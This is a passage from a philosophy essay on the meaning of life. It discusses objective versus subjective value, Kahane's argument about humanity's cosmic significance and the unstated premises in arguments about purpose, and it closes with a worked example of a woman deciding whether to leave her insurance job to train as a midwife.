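- If the only person in the world discovered important truths and was delighted by them, it is not clear that her life would be any more meaningful if knowledge were objectively valuable.
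- Artists can have meaningful lives, but beauty doesn't seem to be objective. If it were, it would be hard to explain why people who have just looked at a painting can't sincerely call it beautiful unless they responded to it with pleasure.

Evers admits he has no decisive argument against Wolf. He explains how people can realise they were wrong by saying that they judge their old standards by their new ones. But suppose a blow to the head turned a botanist into a passionate tile-counter. She too would judge her old standards by her new ones, yet nobody would say she had realised she had been wrong. Wolf can say that the botanist has moved away from the truth about what is worthwhile, while Evers can say only that she has moved away from *our* standards, which gives her no reason to return to them.

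A person can choose between botany and tiles without settling this dispute, because philosophers on both sides can agree that botany is the better choice even if they disagree about why.

### Being small and being important

People who look at the night sky often feel that nothing human matters. Kahane takes this to be a worry about our *significance*, not about whether we have any *value*. For him, a thing's significance is how much attention it deserves, given everything else that has value. An accident that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. The accident is equally bad in all three cases, but it deserves less attention in a broader history because there are more important events to cover.

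The universe is vast, so people assume that the competition must be overwhelming. But it is also nearly empty. As the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote, the stars "may be large but they cannot think or love". Kahane argues:

1. Human beings and other sentient creatures on Earth have value.
2. If there is no life elsewhere, nothing else in the universe has value, or at least nothing that compares with theirs.
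3. So if there is no life elsewhere, they are the most significant things there are, even when we take literally everything into account.

He adds that human beings have a special place among the animals because intelligence brings a distinctive kind of value, whether through thought, love, morality or a greater capacity for well-being.

Someone might object that if the Grand Canyon is valuable even when nobody is looking, then trillions of equally fine canyons on other planets, if they exist, might together outweigh us in value. Kahane finds this conclusion absurd. He says that if God had to choose between magnificent canyons that nobody would ever see and a dull landscape with living creatures in it, God should clearly choose the landscape with the creatures.

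Others object to the idea of cosmic significance. As Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant?* (2017) explains, Bernard Williams thought that being significant from a cosmic point of view means being objectively valuable, and that nothing has objective value. Kahane replies that "cosmic" describes how much we are considering, not where values come from, so people who believe that all values come from human attitudes can still apply them to distant galaxies. He calls the cosmic standpoint a view of everywhere, so Shand's objection to a view from nowhere doesn't apply.

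The argument is a good reply to people who infer that we are unimportant because we are small. But it shows only how our significance ranks against that of other things, and a snail would rank first if it were the only living thing in the universe. Kahane accepts that even a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious in such a universe. He also says that our significance would shrink enormously if there were many other civilisations. Yet parents would still have as much reason to look after their children, so there is an important sense of "matter" that doesn't depend on rank.

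Kahane's conclusion is also about humanity as a whole. He accepts that each of us is insignificant, but attributes this to the billions of other people rather than the size of the universe. This would not comfort the widower who wonders whether his life matters, though he may care more about having mattered to his wife than about how his importance compares with other people's. If there is no life elsewhere, Kahane's conclusion gives humanity an extra reason to avoid disasters, because the extinction of life on Earth might end everything valuable.

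### Premises that people leave out

Arguments about purpose and value often leave out a premise they need. Anyone who uses one of the arguments below has to defend the premise beside it.

| Argument | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| The universe has no purpose, so nothing has value | Only what serves a purpose of the universe has value |
| Someone made us for a purpose, so it is worth serving | Whatever a maker intends is worth serving |
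| Nothing is objectively valuable, so nothing is valuable | To be valuable is to be objectively valuable |
| We care about some things, so they are valuable | To be valuable is to be an object of our concern |
| We are tiny, so we are insignificant | Significance depends on size |

The Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that unbelievers disagree about the argument from a purposeless universe. Many hold that life can be worthwhile without a religious world view, while others agree with religious thinkers that it can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential argument on the religious side is that only God's purpose could be the source of objective values or moral rules that never vary. If that is true, the argument from a purposeless universe has something close to the premise it needs, but its defenders have to explain why a burn would not be bad for a child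 in a universe without a purpose.

The argument from a maker's purpose fails for farm chickens, and could fail for us in the same way. Evers quotes Nagel's suggestion that we might discover that other creatures had bred us for food. Believers can say instead that the purposes of a *perfectly good* maker are worth serving, but they then need an idea of goodness before they can tell whether a maker's purposes qualify.

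The premise about objective value and the premise about concern give rival accounts of what "valuable" means. Kahane points out that the absence of objective values alone doesn't show which account is correct. So someone who has just stopped believing in objective values isn't yet justified in concluding either that nothing is valuable or that everything is as valuable as before.

### Leaving a secure job

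Ruth is 44 and handles household claims for an insurance company in Leeds. The job is secure, and she is thinking of leaving it to train as a midwife.

Suppose a woman whose job involves burst pipes is deciding whether to resign and become a midwife in Leeds. She asks herself what the meaning of life is. She thinks it can't be burst pipes, so she is wasting her life and should resign. But delivering babies is unlikely to be *the* meaning of life either, so by the same reasoning she shouldn't become a midwife. Then she considers that life may have no meaning. In that case nothing she does matters, and she may as well stay and keep her pension. She now has an argument for resigning and an argument for staying, and neither depends on anything about the two jobs.

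On Monday she asks what she wants from a job. She wants to see, most weeks, that her work has helped somebody, and she has to pay for her father's care home. She thinks she has a 20% chance of getting the kind of work she wants if she stays. If she leaves, she has four chances in five of qualifying, and a qualified midwife has perhaps three chances in four of finding such work. If she fails to qualify, she will probably return to a job like her present one. Her chance of getting the work she wants if she leaves is therefore

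(0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64

She has a 95% chance of keeping up her father's fees if she stays and a 60% chance if she leaves. Leaving is bad for this end but good for the other, and she cannot use Finlay's formula to determine which end is more important.

So she looks at the ends themselves. She asks whether she would still want to be a midwife if nobody thanked or admired her for it. She decides she would, although she notices she has been looking forward to telling people at parties. Her father's care is different because it matters for his sake, whether or not she feels like paying for it. She won't accept a 40% risk that he will lose his place, however much she wants to leave.

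That gives her something to work on. Her father still owns a flat, and selling it would cover his fees for the three years of her training. She could then leave with little added risk to his place. She still doesn't know what human beings are for, but none of the decisions she has to make this year depend on it. She rings an estate agent and applies for a course that starts the following autumn.
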